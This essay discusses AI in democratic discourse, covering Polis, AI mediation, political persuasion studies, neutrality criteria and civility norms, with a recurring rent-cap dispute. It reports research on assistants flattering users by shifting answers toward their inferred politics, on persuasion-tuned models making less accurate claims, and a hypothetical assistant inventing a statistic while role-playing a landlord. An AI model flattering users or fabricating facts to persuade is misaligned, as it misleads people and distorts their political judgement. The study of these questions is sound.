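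Polis, an open-source platform that Taiwan's government has often used, looks for agreement among its participants. They submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they can't reply to one another. The software scores agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It groups people who voted alike, then picks out the statements that each group supported most and labels them consensus comments.

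Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, questions that name. She describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial because the statements it identified as consensus were unrelated. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person. Polis's developers describe consensus as already present in people's opinions but hidden by political manoeuvring. Connor thinks this treats conflict as noise for software to remove, and warns of "illusions of consensus".

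Her best evidence comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents used Polis in 2018 to say what should change in their area. Polis's developers later gave those data to Anthropic's Claude and asked it for new comments likely to win consensus. Claude wrote things like "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' most popular statements were much more pointed. For example, 143 people agreed that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots", while 4 disagreed. And 509 agreed that officials with a connection to a project shouldn't vote on it, while 23 disagreed.

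Claude's comments tended to ask residents to do things for their community, while the residents mostly wanted things from their local government and its utility company. This is a strong example for agonists. The residents agreed overwhelmingly, including about who had too much power, but Claude's summary included the agreement and left out whom they opposed.

This was one experiment with a 2023 model, and Claude worked from a summary that left out the street names and the internet companies. Nobody in Bowling Green voted on its comments, so they might have done badly. A current model with a better prompt could surely write something sharper, but the prompt would have to call for it, which "likely to get consensus" doesn't. The episode also suggests that Polis leaves more room for conflict than Connor fears, since it recorded the residents' complaint about developers.

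### Where are the organised groups?

Connor builds on a broader criticism from political scientists, who think AI engineers wrongly picture democracy as a system for combining individuals' opinions. Most people who take part in politics do so as members of a party, a union, a church or an association, and they often work out what they want by belonging to it. Unlike five strangers who agree on a paragraph and log off, these groups last, so a side that loses can try again the next year.

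Doran Schrantz, who used to direct ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and others, has described what it takes to hold such a group together. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition survived because its leaders had met regularly for years to bargain over what each part of it wanted, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation. A machine that compared the members' opinions on abortion would have found little common ground and missed their reasons for staying together.

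The criticism doesn't rule out AI mediation inside organised groups. The tenants' association has four hundred households, and the organiser can't know what all of them would accept in exchange for a weaker cap. A mediator could help her find out before she negotiates. The members already share a cause and will meet again, so the tool would serve their organisation rather than replace it.

### The case for mediation, and for keeping it out of the council chamber

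Defenders of AI mediation mostly argue that it can include more people. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, so nearly everyone is left out. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that public hearings favour people who have time and confidence, and that social media companies make money from divisive content. An AI system can translate for a participant, summarise thousands of comments or prompt someone to reflect, and including each additional person costs very little. They accept that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that such systems work reliably elsewhere.

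Scale may also weaken the protection that minorities had in the small groups. Enríquez and colleagues cite research by Zhu and others, who found that summaries by language models systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the comments. A dissenter in a group of five can see that the statement ignored her and say so, but in a city of a hundred thousand she may never find out. The Habermas Machine's designers have suggested splitting a thousand people into a hundred small groups and combining the groups' statements in stages, so that participants could inspect each step, but nobody has yet shown that a minority's objection would still appear in the final statement.

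Participants' time is limited too. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, however fast the mediator works, and proposes delegating this work to AI representatives. That would save time by removing citizens from the discussion. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that people can't develop civic virtues, or meet opponents who might change their minds, if a machine takes part for them.

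Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among things people have said from AI that writes a new statement for them to agree to. They favour the first and think the second risks doing the participants' job for them. Polis takes the first approach and the Habermas Machine the second, although they cite both as promising. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because participants criticise and rank the Habermas Machine's statements. Still, the Bowling Green example supports their preference, since the residents' own words were more useful than Claude's.

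Lazar and Manuali accept that a language model can help people find compromises, but doubt that politics is short of proposals. Participants in an experiment are usually open-minded and have little to lose. If a real rent cap were at stake, people would notice which side had suggested a compromise and judge it accordingly. The losing side also needs a reason to accept defeat. A show of hands provides one because anyone can check the count, but nobody can fully explain why a language model drafted one sentence rather than another.

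They conclude that language models should stay out of formal decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and criticise the government. Their argument fits the rent dispute. If the organiser and the secretary ask an assistant to draft a joint statement, either of them can refuse to sign it, so the model's opacity does little harm. If the council let a model work out the fairest cap and adopted the answer, the landlords could reasonably ask why they should be bound by it.

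The experiments also suggest a better way to handle the joint statement. The Habermas Machine works from what every party has written in their own words. The organiser's assistant has only her account of the landlords, which is a poor guide to what they would accept. Before drafting, it could ask her to get a paragraph from the secretary, and it could then send the draft to both sides for criticism. Minority views gained the most weight during revision, so the secretary's objections are probably worth waiting for.

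### Designs that leave the disagreement alone

AI can improve a political conversation without trying to settle it. In "Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse" (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired about 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant that occasionally suggested another way to phrase a message before they sent it. The suggestion might restate the other person's point, acknowledge it or put the message more politely. The writer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

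The suggestions improved the tone and the reported quality of the conversations. They also increased what the researchers call democratic reciprocity, a willingness to respect opponents and their right to argue for their views. Attitudes to gun policy did not change, which may slightly disappoint deliberative democrats. The result is close to ideal for Mouffe, because people who still disagree are more willing to treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies.

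Sanders would object that politeness is one of the three techniques, and an assistant that keeps suggesting it could teach a tenant that the council will listen to her about her son's asthma only if she sounds calm. It therefore matters that she can reject the suggestion. She can also restate an opponent's point without being polite, for example by saying, "You think a cap will leave you no money for repairs, and I think you never did any."

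Lazar and Manuali describe another approach, *Generative Social Choice* by Fish and colleagues, which produces a list of statements instead of a single one. Every large enough group of participants who think alike must have a statement on the list that represents them. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of people said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. On a divisive question like this, a list of what the main camps believe seems more honest than one paragraph for everybody. But it doesn't resolve how the camps can live together, and the 16 per cent who felt less well represented may be those with the most unusual views.

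Other tools work on the discussion itself. According to Enríquez and colleagues, Behrendt and others tested a module on the participation platform adhocracy+ that recommends comments to users. The module increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion without making them feel less in control. Another kind of tool looks for aspects of a debate that nobody has raised and suggests questions about them.

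This second kind of help could benefit either ideal, depending on which omissions the tool flags. In a discussion of the rent cap, it might flag that nobody has mentioned repairs, or that nobody has asked why private owners supply most of the city's housing, the question Mouffe would expect everyone to overlook. A tool trained on past debates would be more likely to bring up repairs.

### How persuasive is AI?

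An AI that argues with users has to favour a side, which a mediator shouldn't do. Enríquez and colleagues cite work by Bai and others, who found that messages written by language models changed people's views on policy as effectively as messages written by humans.

Voters are harder to persuade in elections, since many have already made up their minds, but AI moves some of them too. In "Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues" (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump one moved about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

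The American difference complicates tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's paired prompts check whether a model helps both sides equally willingly and well. A model could pass and still be more persuasive for one side, either because it argues that side better or because the other side's voters are easier to persuade. A company can correct the first cause but probably shouldn't try to correct the second, because that would require deliberately writing weaker arguments for one party.

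In "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade people, with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear AI will do, made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

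OpenAI's strictest political rule forbids tailored persuasion but allows a general case for either side. On this evidence, the rule restricts one of the weaker techniques and permits the strongest. It still favours messages that other people can see and check, but it protects the person in the conversation much less than its strictness suggests.

### When the user asks for an opponent

If the assistant is as persuasive as these experiments suggest, the organiser could become less sure of the cap after rehearsing against it on Tuesday night. A deliberative democrat wouldn't mind this if the arguments were good, but her members might still object.

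She can't consent properly to that risk if she doesn't know about it. The assistant could mention at the start that people often find these arguments convincing, and offer to answer them from the tenants' side afterwards. This takes only a sentence and doesn't weaken the landlord's case. It also gives her a reply, which she needs for Thursday anyway.

Accuracy is the more serious problem. Suppose the assistant, playing the landlord, tells her that a neighbouring city lost a third of its new housing after it passed a cap. A real landlord might say this and be wrong. But if the assistant invents the figure to make the part convincing, she may abandon a sound argument or repeat the false number to her members. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings suggest that pushing a model to be more persuasive makes false claims more likely. She asked for a one-sided opponent but had no reason to want a dishonest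 one, so the assistant should keep its factual claims true even in character, or tell her which ones to check.

Refusing to argue is also risky, because the easiest alternative is to agree with the user. In experiments by Enríquez and colleagues, chatbots that validated people's views made those people more extreme and more certain. Users thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were biased, although the researchers had made them equally biased in opposite directions. A company that uses user ratings to judge whether its assistant is politically fair may therefore end up with one that flatters its users.

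Enríquez tested a gentler method, in which the AI asked questions that prompted people to make the case for their position, and supplied no arguments or outside information. Participants became less extreme and more willing to engage with the other party, and felt no less in control than those in the other conditions. Their arguments didn't improve. The change seems to have come from thinking about other people's perspectives.

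This avoids the problem of invented facts, and a user who dislikes being lectured might prefer it. But it would be a poor rehearsal, because the secretary won't ask the organiser how she came to feel this way about rents. It also isn't neutral between the two ideals. In the experiment, a move away from the extreme counts as an improvement, which it may be on many questions. But a tenant who gives the rent cap 10 out of 10 might have thought about it for years, and an assistant whose questions reliably bring her down to 8 has taken a position on how strongly people should hold their views.

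## Can an assistant be neutral between the two ideals?

A company that doesn't want its assistant to decide how strongly people should hold their views might try to stay out of the dispute between deliberative and agonistic theorists. Its assistant could describe each side fairly in an even tone and let users do what they like with the answer. Agonists reply that this approach already takes a position in the dispute.

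### What a rule of balance decides

Agonists object that a rule of balance takes a position while appearing not to. Anyone balancing an answer must first decide which positions count as sides and which tone counts as reasonable. If the organiser asks about the rent vote, an assistant might give one measured paragraph to supporters of the cap and another to opponents. That leaves out anyone who thinks the city should own most rental housing, and it makes the organiser's anger seem like the wrong way to discuss rents. The assistant mentions neither decision, so a reader may take both for facts about the dispute.

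*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a language model trained to make moral judgements, states that "having no stance is also a stance". For example, an assistant might suggest settling the question of Catalan independence "within the constitutional framework". Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scored that moderate-sounding answer as leaning towards the unionists. Spain's constitution declares the nation indissoluble, so anyone who accepts the framework has already conceded most of the argument.

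Definitions of neutrality often cover tone as well. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models judge encyclopaedia articles against an eight-part definition that included proportionate coverage of significant views, non-persuasive language and an "even, impartial tone". Removing this definition from a sample of the prompts left 86 per cent of the judgements exactly the same, so the models may apply much the same definition by default. It is sensible for an encyclopaedia, but an article that presented tenants and landlords equally well, each in their own furious words, would fail it on tone. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) points out that, for Mouffe, calm criticism is only one form of legitimate conflict.

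Tone can also affect whether people notice a disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot agreed with them, but disagreement was harder to recognise, especially when the chatbot spoke for their own party. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone may be partly why.

### Neutral between parties, or between ideals?

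The charge combines the claim that an assistant can't be neutral between parties with the claim that it can't be neutral between ideals of discourse. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues for both without separating them. Its arguments about parties are that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too, and that doing nothing favours the stronger side. It also argues that neutrality itself affirms tolerance and civility, which is an argument about ideals.

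An assistant could be neutral between political sides without being neutral between the two ideals, or the reverse. If it inserts a concession into every political speech, it treats the organiser and the landlords' secretary alike but favours deliberation. An assistant that writes both calm and angry speeches for tenants but only dull ones for landlords favours the tenants, even though it treats the two ideals alike.

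Perfect neutrality between parties seems impossible, partly because nobody can say where the neutral point is. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared language models with Swiss politics using a voting-advice questionnaire and real referendums, and found that the models' apparent lean depended on the method. But Fisher and colleagues also quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought neutrality could be a matter of degree. An assistant that helps the organiser and the secretary equally well is more neutral than one that helps only one of them.

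An assistant can be partly neutral between the two ideals. It can write militant and conciliatory speeches equally well, and provide either on request. But its default behaviour can't be neutral, because when the organiser asks what the cap would do, the answer has to have some tone and include some set of positions.

This concession is less damaging than agonists might hope. An agonist who asks for information also wants to know what the other side thinks, if only to beat it. A company can therefore defend a balanced explanation on the ground that the user asked for one, without claiming that calm exchange is the best kind of politics. The same defence doesn't extend to speeches. Philosophers call this kind of defence neutrality of justification, and Fisher and colleagues accept that it may be possible for people who already value tolerance.

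### Asking both sides to approve

Someone still has to judge whether a balanced explanation is fair. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes letting the opposed sides judge. Researchers would show people an answer and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others. People could say yes even if they disagreed with the answer. The best answer has what he calls maximum equal approval, meaning that each side approves of it at the same rate and that rate is as high as possible.

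Suppose the two sides of the rent dispute rate three answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters of the cap | Opponents of the cap | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the tenants' case, with a sentence on repairs | 85% | 45% | 65% | 40 points |
| B: both cases in full | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| C: "Housing is a complex issue" | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

A has the highest average, but B wins. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure formally. It first discards any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. This removes C, because B does better with both sides. A stays, because no other answer pleases supporters as much. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, the procedure picks B because it has the smallest gap between the sides.

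Choosing by the average would let the 24 points that A gains among supporters outweigh the 16 it loses among opponents. Weighting the average by each side's size would be worse for a minority. If three-quarters of the city supported the cap, A would score 75 and B would still score 61, so the larger side could usually get an answer that suited it.

Equality can require one side to lose much more than the other gains, though. If B had managed only 46 per cent with each side, it would still have won, although supporters would have lost 39 points and opponents would have gained only one. Stray and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because rewording an answer can usually produce a result in between. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

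One study tested whether people who disagree about an issue can approve of the same answer. It used 200 questions about 20 contested American issues, taken from Reddit posts, with eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of different models, two argued for one side each, and one was balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

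On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of the balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers averaged about 0.75 among people on the side they favoured and less than 0.5 among those on the other. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. On average, people therefore approved only a little less of an answer that included their opponents' views than of one that took their own side, but on some issues the difference was large. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side.

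This is good evidence that balance can be popular, but the balanced answers were also calm, and each ended by telling readers that reasonable people disagree. The study can't separate approval of the balance from approval of the manner. An agonist might propose a ninth answer, with one paragraph by the tenants' best campaigner and another by the landlords'. Stray's criterion would allow that answer to win if both sides approved of it.

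The purpose behind the criterion is less neutral. Stray and colleagues want AI to "bridge instead of further fracture a polarized society", which many deliberative democrats would endorse. But Stray also draws on Mouffe. He thinks her assumption that factions have incompatible values is probably realistic. He also thinks that excluding people with repugnant views from democratic processes risks a collapse into "brute power politics", and that the people on each side deserve equal respect even if their ideas don't.

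### Facts, outsiders and many parties

Approval can be a poor test of answers to factual questions. Suppose court records show that evictions in the city rose last year, but many opponents of the cap believe they fell. An answer that reports the rise might get 80 per cent approval from supporters and 35 per cent from opponents, while one that calls the figures disputed gets 50 per cent from each. The second answer is better by Stray's criterion, although it is misleading.

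Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by studying questions of value, such as whether to have a carbon tax. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the truth. But people object only to errors they recognise, and a side that is confidently wrong may object to the correction. It would be safer to compare only accurate answers. Somebody would then have to decide which answers are accurate, but checking a court record is easier than judging whether a paragraph about landlords is fair.

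Stray would not want an assistant to hedge every mention of a round Earth. But if the user believes the Earth is flat, Stray would want the assistant to include the best case for that view, and would hope the user finds the case against it more convincing. OpenAI's simpler rule is that the assistant should follow the evidence whoever is asking.

People who belong to neither side present a different problem. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides by grouping people according to their opinions. If an answer has room for *k* sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed representation. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit, and with five the guarantee starts at 20 per cent. If 3 per cent of the city want public ownership of most rental housing, an answer would need at least 34 sides to guarantee them a place. The survey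 also leaves out the nurse who will move to the city next spring.

So the criterion doesn't resolve the part of the agonistic charge about who counts as a side, because an idea still has to be popular before people are sure to hear about it. It does make the decision explicit, which is better than leaving it to a model's default behavior.

Stray and colleagues also consider the objection that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities. They reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, and equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. In the rent dispute, though, the landlords are the smaller side and own the buildings, so equal approval would help the more powerful side. Their other replies are stronger. Each side may claim that the other has more power, and landlords could point to the tenants' votes. An assistant that openly favoured the weaker side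 would also lose the stronger side's trust, and could then no longer inform both.

Even in a country with many parties, an assistant could often manage with two or three sides if it identified them issue by issue, since parties line up differently on different issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' support for political propositions with the positions of Sweden's parties before the 2026 election. On one proposition, the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats were on the same side. But the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats want to repeal the Gender Recognition Act, which the Moderates helped to pass.

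An assistant would struggle to win equal approval from every party's supporters when asked "Which party should I vote for?" With two sides, a writer can give up a little approval from one to gain a little from the other until both approve equally. With eight parties, adding a paragraph to satisfy one may annoy several others, and the answer soon becomes too long to read. Stray and colleagues say their method extends to more than two sides, but they have tested it only on two-sided issues in the United States.

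### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, so they list eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. The table applies these approaches to the rent vote.

| Approximation | What the assistant or company does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the cap. | A tenant may not learn what her rights are. |
| Avoidance | Explains how council votes work instead. | The user doesn't get an answer. |
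| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view. | Somebody has to define "reasonable", and the answer may be long. |
| Output transparency | Gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted. | The answer may still influence people. |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives tenants and landlords the same answer. | It can't adapt to what a user needs. |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning. | Users hear less from the other side. |
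| System transparency | Publishes the model's known leanings. | People can be swayed by a bias they know about. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different leanings compete. | Users may be confused, and some assistants may be unsafe. |

No company could adopt all eight approaches to neutrality, since uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues expect developers to choose an approach according to the question. An assistant might answer "Where can I vote?" directly but give several views on abortion.

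Most of the list concerns neutrality between parties, but transparency also helps answer the agonistic charge. An assistant could end its explanation by saying, "This covers the two positions before the council. Some residents want the city to own more housing, and I can explain their case too." The answer would still leave out those residents' case, but the user would know about the omission. This would partly meet Mouffe's demand that people who close a discussion take responsibility for closing it.

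### Leaving it to the market

Another response is to give up on a neutral assistant and rely on having several different ones. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that models differ in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked what its writer probably thought of the person. This avoids the unstable answers that models tend to give when asked directly about their politics.

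The models' assessments varied with the language of the prompt and the region where the developer was based. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to many Soviet and North Korean leaders. Among the American models, Google's was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's to people associated with national sovereignty.

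Buyl and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If that is right, developers have more control over this bias than they would if it came only from the text the models learned from.

Buyl and colleagues suggest that this variety could count as healthy on Mouffe's model of democracy. They warn that politicians could abuse a legal requirement of neutrality, and would rather have regulators prevent monopolies and require companies to disclose the choices that shape a model's leanings. The United States once required balance from broadcasters. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine made them cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because frequencies were scarce. According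 to *AI's Political Architecture*, critics thought the doctrine created false equivalence, and many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid controversy. Frequencies don't limit the number of assistants, although only a few companies make the popular ones.

Mouffe's theory supports Buyl and colleagues' suggestion less than they imply. A model that favours North Korean leaders is hardly an adversary in her sense, and even two democratic assistants with opposite leanings never confront each other, because each talks privately to its own users. They may also write in the same calm register, in which case users can choose between political leanings but not between the two ideals.

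The market may not be very diverse either. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral ranked the Swedish propositions in much the same order. Grok differed more. Its average correlation with the other models was 0.63, while Claude and Gemini each averaged 0.82. A Swedish voter who compared several assistants would often have got much the same opinion from each.

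### Will people choose the assistant that agrees with them?

If the market became more diverse, people might simply choose an assistant on their own side. In an experiment reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), 1,884 Americans assessed four AI systems, then chose one to help them answer questions and were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. In 71 per cent of cases, people returned to a system they had previously preferred, though they may have thought it was better.

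Törnberg and colleagues worry that this sorting could reinforce itself. If a company trains its model on feedback from its own users, and those users are mostly on one side, the model may move further towards that side and attract more users from it. To test part of this process, they trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90 per cent Republican. On new questions that divide the parties, the two models chose different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model family.

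The experiment used deliberately lopsided audiences, and some of the divergence may be random variation in training. It also didn't show that users would notice these particular differences and switch. It therefore shows only that the process could happen. In a smaller test, training both models on feedback from the whole population reduced the divergence from 32 to 4 per cent. But somebody would then have to decide whose preferences go into the common pool and how much a minority's should count, which is the same problem Stray has with choosing the sides.

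Stray and colleagues' findings are somewhat reassuring, because people who lose only a little when an assistant includes the other side have little reason to leave it. People would be most tempted to leave over issues like abortion, where conservatives lost a lot.

Sorting matters more because people seem to learn something useful from an assistant that disagrees with them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes talking with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. They came away less hostile to that party than people who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. This goes beyond what the deliberative polls would suggest, because their participants had met real opponents. The result suggests that someone who only uses a congenial assistant would miss this benefit, but it doesn't show what a fiercer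 opponent would do, because both chatbots followed the same norms of politeness.

### Letting the user choose the mode

An assistant could instead offer several modes of discourse and let each user pick one. The organiser might choose an explainer first, then an opponent, then a partisan speechwriter. Models can already switch between such roles. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that the same models gave balanced answers when asked a contested question and argued one side when asked to debate. When asked to judge a debate, they often took definite positions of their own.

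Letting the user choose the style of discussion serves both ideals better than any single style could. This differs from choosing an assistant that agrees with her, because a user who picks "argue against me" is choosing disagreement. It also leaves the decision with her, as long as the assistant doesn't guess what she wants from politics.

Some assistants do seem to guess users' politics and adjust their answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, through its memory and custom instructions, and found that its answers on other topics changed with the politics it had inferred. Timoneda found something similar in 7,500 conversations with six assistants, in which scripted users revealed their views before asking a question. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards whatever the user believed, while Google's Gemma refused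 to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but didn't move towards their views. None of these users had chosen a mode or could see what the assistant told the others.

Even when users can choose freely, many will keep the default, so the company that sets it still has most of the influence. The company may also be wrong about where its default sits politically. In the ChatGPT experiment, the answers given to a user with no stated politics were closest to those given to left-leaning users. Stray thinks competition between products can't make up for a bad default, because people will ask a popular assistant thousands of controversial questions that no designer foresaw. One of his examples is the question of which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, which a model answered differently in Armenian and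 Azerbaijani.

A company could avoid preselecting a mode by having the assistant ask what kind of help the user wants when they first raise a political question. Some users would find this tiresome, but it would show them that they had a choice. The company would still decide which options to list, including whether an organiser could choose "help me win this".

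## Which norms should an assistant promote, and which should it decline to adopt?

If an assistant offers to help an organiser win, somebody has to decide what it may do for her. The decision depends partly on whether an assistant takes part in politics or is only a tool that citizens use.

### Is an assistant a party to politics?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think conversational agents should meet the norms of democratic discussion without having the rights of citizens. Theories of democracy disagree about how much restraint people owe one another, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find a shared minimum that agents should also meet: no insults, no threats and no wilful subversion of public discussion. Because a conversational agent isn't yet a citizen or a moral agent, it has no right of free speech, and nobody has to tolerate the opinions it appears to hold. Microsoft therefore violated nobody's rights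 in 2016 when it withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day for posting obscene and inflammatory messages.

They add that how agents speak will influence whether people keep up conventions of civility. By the same reasoning, a rude assistant could weaken those conventions, and one that always sounds measured could make them so strict that people come to see ordinary political anger as a fault.

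Paolo Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the claims to truth, rightness and sincerity that Habermas describes. Someone who makes these claims has experience of the world, belongs to a society and has an inner life. Monti thinks a chatbot has none of these, so it can produce the words of a claim but can't vouch for it. It also can't contest and revise a developer's ban on a word. He therefore calls chatbots "linguistic machines" and denies that they are full communicative agents.

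They still affect people who are. Habermas holds that people work out what they need by talking with others who can challenge them and be challenged in return. If the organiser discusses rents with an assistant on Tuesday night, she may start calling her members' problem "affordability", though on Monday she called it being driven out. Monti fears value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for an institution's ready-made version of a value taking over a person's own thinking. Monti also counts filters on political opinions or styles of expression as domination, a power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices, because the public has no say in the filters.

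The claim that every filter is arbitrary is too broad, since a published rule against threatening councillors is hardly arbitrary. The claim applies much better to an assistant that quietly softens a speech.

Together the two papers suggest treating the assistant's own statements differently from the words it writes for someone else. A company can restrict the assistant's own statements quite freely, because the assistant has no right to speak. The company needs a stronger reason to restrict what the assistant writes for the organiser's speech on Wednesday, because the speech will be hers and she does have that right.

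### Truth, standing and balance

Accuracy is the easiest norm to defend. Agonists have fewer arguments against lying than deliberative democrats do, but Mouffe wants citizens to choose between real alternatives, and tenants who believe in two hundred invented eviction notices aren't choosing between real alternatives. Monti's argument adds a reason specific to machines. A chatbot can't take responsibility for a claim, so the organiser will have to defend it when a reporter asks where she got the number. The norm covers only what an audience would take as fact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that satire deliberately breaks norms to expose hypocrisy, and a line like "They'd charge us for the air if they could meter it" misleads nobody.

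Both ideals also require people to recognise their opponents' standing, but deliberative democrats ask for more. If the secretary brings up repairs, deliberative democrats think the organiser owes him an answer. Mouffe thinks the organiser need only accept his right to make the argument and try to win. An assistant can promote Mouffe's weaker requirement everywhere, because deliberative democrats accept it too, and let the user decide whether to go further.

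When a user asks for information, both ideals favour balance, though an agonist will also ask who chose which sides to include, which Stray's test of equal approval doesn't settle. Delacroix's *Designing with Uncertainty* proposes interfaces that show answers from several models trained on different data, so that users can see how a value judgement might have differed. That is a lot to read for someone who has to vote within days. An assistant could achieve some of the same effect with a sentence naming a position its answer omits, or by giving each side's own word, "eviction" or "non-renewal", beside the neutral one.

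The deliberative and agonistic ideals differ on whether an assistant should offer counter-arguments that nobody requested. *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship* (Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi, 2024) lists humility and imaginative engagement with other viewpoints among the virtues deliberation needs. Formosa and colleagues suggest that language models could help people acquire such virtues by giving both sides of an argument and looking for weaknesses in the user's own. An agonist would object that the organiser has already chosen her side. A constant supply of opposing arguments might also discourage some supporters from turning out, though this is only an inference so far.

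Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a way to decide, drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice. A good contribution to a conversation is relevant to its purpose and gives about as much information as that purpose requires. The landlords' argument therefore belongs in the answer if the organiser asks whether a rent cap would hurt repairs, but not if she asks for a chant.

Some users haven't chosen a side. A tenant might write, "I suppose I'm for the cap, but I feel sorry for the old man who owns our building." Delacroix wants some assistants to let people explore such half-formed thoughts before they have to defend a position in public. Such an assistant could ask this tenant what worries her about the old man without steering her towards a view. Delacroix offers this as one design among several, and it would frustrate a user who just wants a speech written. So an assistant should raise counter-arguments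 when the user's question calls for them, but shouldn't adopt a general duty to do so.

### Civility and anger

The case for a civil tone is practical as well as moral. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it helps people with different beliefs cooperate, makes violence less likely and protects self-esteem. They would keep only the conventions that express real respect, because they acknowledge that many societies have demanded elaborate politeness from the people they oppressed.

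Teresa Bejan, in *Mere Civility*, finds a less demanding standard in seventeenth-century disputes about religion. Her introduction to the book, also titled *Mere Civility* (The Immanent Frame, 2017), compares three thinkers. Thomas Hobbes wanted the sovereign to regulate what citizens said, to spare them the unpleasantness of disagreeing. John Locke wanted sincere, respectful disagreement, and refused toleration to Catholics, atheists and the intolerant. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, despised most other people's religion and constantly tried to convert them, but he thought a tolerant society had room for them all. Bejan calls Williams's standard mere civility. It allows mutual contempt, as long as people put up with each other's incivility and keep engaging.

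An assistant that refuses to discuss elections applies a mild version of Hobbes's solution, while one that answers everything in a measured, charitable tone is closer to Locke's. Williams's solution is the closest to Mouffe's view. Bejan also describes an early attempt to regulate tone by law, Maryland's Toleration Act of 1649, which banned seventeen offensive names, including "Puritan" and "popish priest". The ban proved difficult to enforce without persecuting groups that people already considered uncivil. A list of forbidden political insults would give an assistant a similar problem, since "slumlord" may be abuse or a fair description of a landlord.

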